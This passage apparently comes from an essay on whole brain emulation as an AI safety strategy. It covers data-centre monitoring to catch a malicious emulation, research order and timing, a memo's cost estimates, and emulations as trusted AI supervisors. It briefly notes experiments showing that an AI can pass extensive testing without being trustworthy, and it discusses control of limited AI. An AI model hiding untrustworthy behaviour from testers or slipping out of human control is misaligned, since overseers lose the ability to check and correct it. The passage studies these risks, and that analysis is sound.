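Security also affects whether researchers should publish their methods and software. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software because they see some reasons to think good security is possible.

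By the memo's estimate, a thief would need about 20,000 H100s to run one emulation, and the chips alone would draw about 14 megawatts. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, argues that a malicious emulation would reveal itself by using so much power and acquiring hardware, except in the largest data centres, which it says operators monitor constantly. Early emulations could hardly run anywhere else, so catching a malicious one would depend on how good that monitoring is. Still, guarding a few hundred data centres is much easier than guarding every gaming computer, which Byrnes's algorithm might require.

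### Bringing emulation forward

Eckersley and Sandberg also concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Sandberg had already suggested in 2010 that developing emulation early could avoid a late and sharp takeoff. He thought solving AI's software problems early would also work, but that somebody would have done it already if it were easy. More funding, however, could speed up progress in scanning and neuroscience.

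*Why early singularities are softer* acknowledges that the plan could fail if neuroscience progresses slowly, which would lead to the same kind of overhang as a late AI. Sandberg still thought emulation had an advantage in making the new minds safe, and that an early start would at least give people more time to try.

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on the order of research complicates the plan. They thought emulation might be safer if researchers scanned brains before fully understanding them, because more people would then be emulated at the start, which could prevent a handful of people from making up the whole emulated population. But this order leaves neuroscience until last, while computers keep improving. They described this part of their advice as weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

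The plan made more sense in 2010 than it does now, when computers are probably powerful enough for emulation but neuroscience is not advanced enough. More funding for neuroscience could keep the hardware surplus from growing, but hardware could be the last requirement met only if emulations need much more detail than the 2025 models include.

### The case against relying on emulation now

The 2026 memo's main objection is that emulation will come too late. Its author expects advanced AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before the first human emulation. By the time emulations arrived, people would already have made many of the decisions that emulations were supposed to help with.

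An emulated expert costing about $40,000 an hour would have to offer something that living people and ordinary AI couldn't. The memo considers copying a trusted person, improving an emulation until it becomes superintelligent, and studying one as an example of human values, but finds all three options weak. Living people can supervise AI more cheaply, and researchers can interview them to learn about human values. Making a person much more intelligent could alter their personality far more than ordinary drugs do.

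The memo also questions whether an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can inspect the internal workings of language models more easily than those of people, and will have tested the models far more extensively. An emulated person would wake up in circumstances nobody had ever experienced, possibly with brain functions that the programmers had got slightly wrong. These are good reasons not to trust an emulation automatically. But Vaid's experiments show that extensive testing does not guarantee that an AI is trustworthy, and people have much more experience of judging human character than of judging AI.

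A rough calculation in the memo estimates how much $100 million of early funding would help:

1. There is a 10 percent chance that emulations could improve safety in a way that nothing cheaper could.
2. If they could, there is a 10 percent chance that political conditions would allow a worldwide moratorium on AI.
3. The money would bring emulation forward by about nine days, with a 0.3 percent chance that this made the difference between arriving before the moratorium collapsed and arriving after.
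4. Emulation would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points.

Multiplying these gives a reduction of about three in a million. The author made up most of the inputs and describes the model as very stylized. If the first two chances were 50 percent each, the benefit would be 25 times as large. The estimate also leaves out any harm from speeding up brain-like AI.

People who still favour emulation can answer the objection about timing by proposing that limited AI come first. Salamon raises the possibility of using a limited AI, which people could still partly control, to develop emulations that would then help build more capable AI. Developers would have to hold back the limited AI's successors for at least six months, and probably more than a year, while the laboratory work continued. A longer pause would make the plan more realistic, though chips might keep accumulating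 during it.

The high cost matters less if emulations serve as a few trusted supervisors rather than a large workforce. Ten would cost about $3.5 billion a year, which is little compared with the nearly $1 trillion companies spend each year on AI chips and data centres. But at human speed they could do little that ten living supervisors couldn't. The main differences would be that employers could copy a supervisor who had proved reliable, restart one from a saved state, or test one repeatedly in situations it didn't remember.

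Bostrom thought promoting emulation made sense only for people who were very pessimistic about solving the control problem for AI without it, and not very worried about brain-like AI, competing powers or a second transition. They would also have to expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, which few people now do.

The objection that emulation research helps AI developers would be much weaker if somebody had already discovered the brain's main learning algorithm. An emulation project could then add little dangerous knowledge, and even some critics think it might be worth racing to finish one. But Byrnes expects superintelligence within about two years of the new algorithm attracting attention. To finish in time, the project would probably need most of the scanning and cell models ready before the discovery, or an agreement that stopped everyone else from using it.
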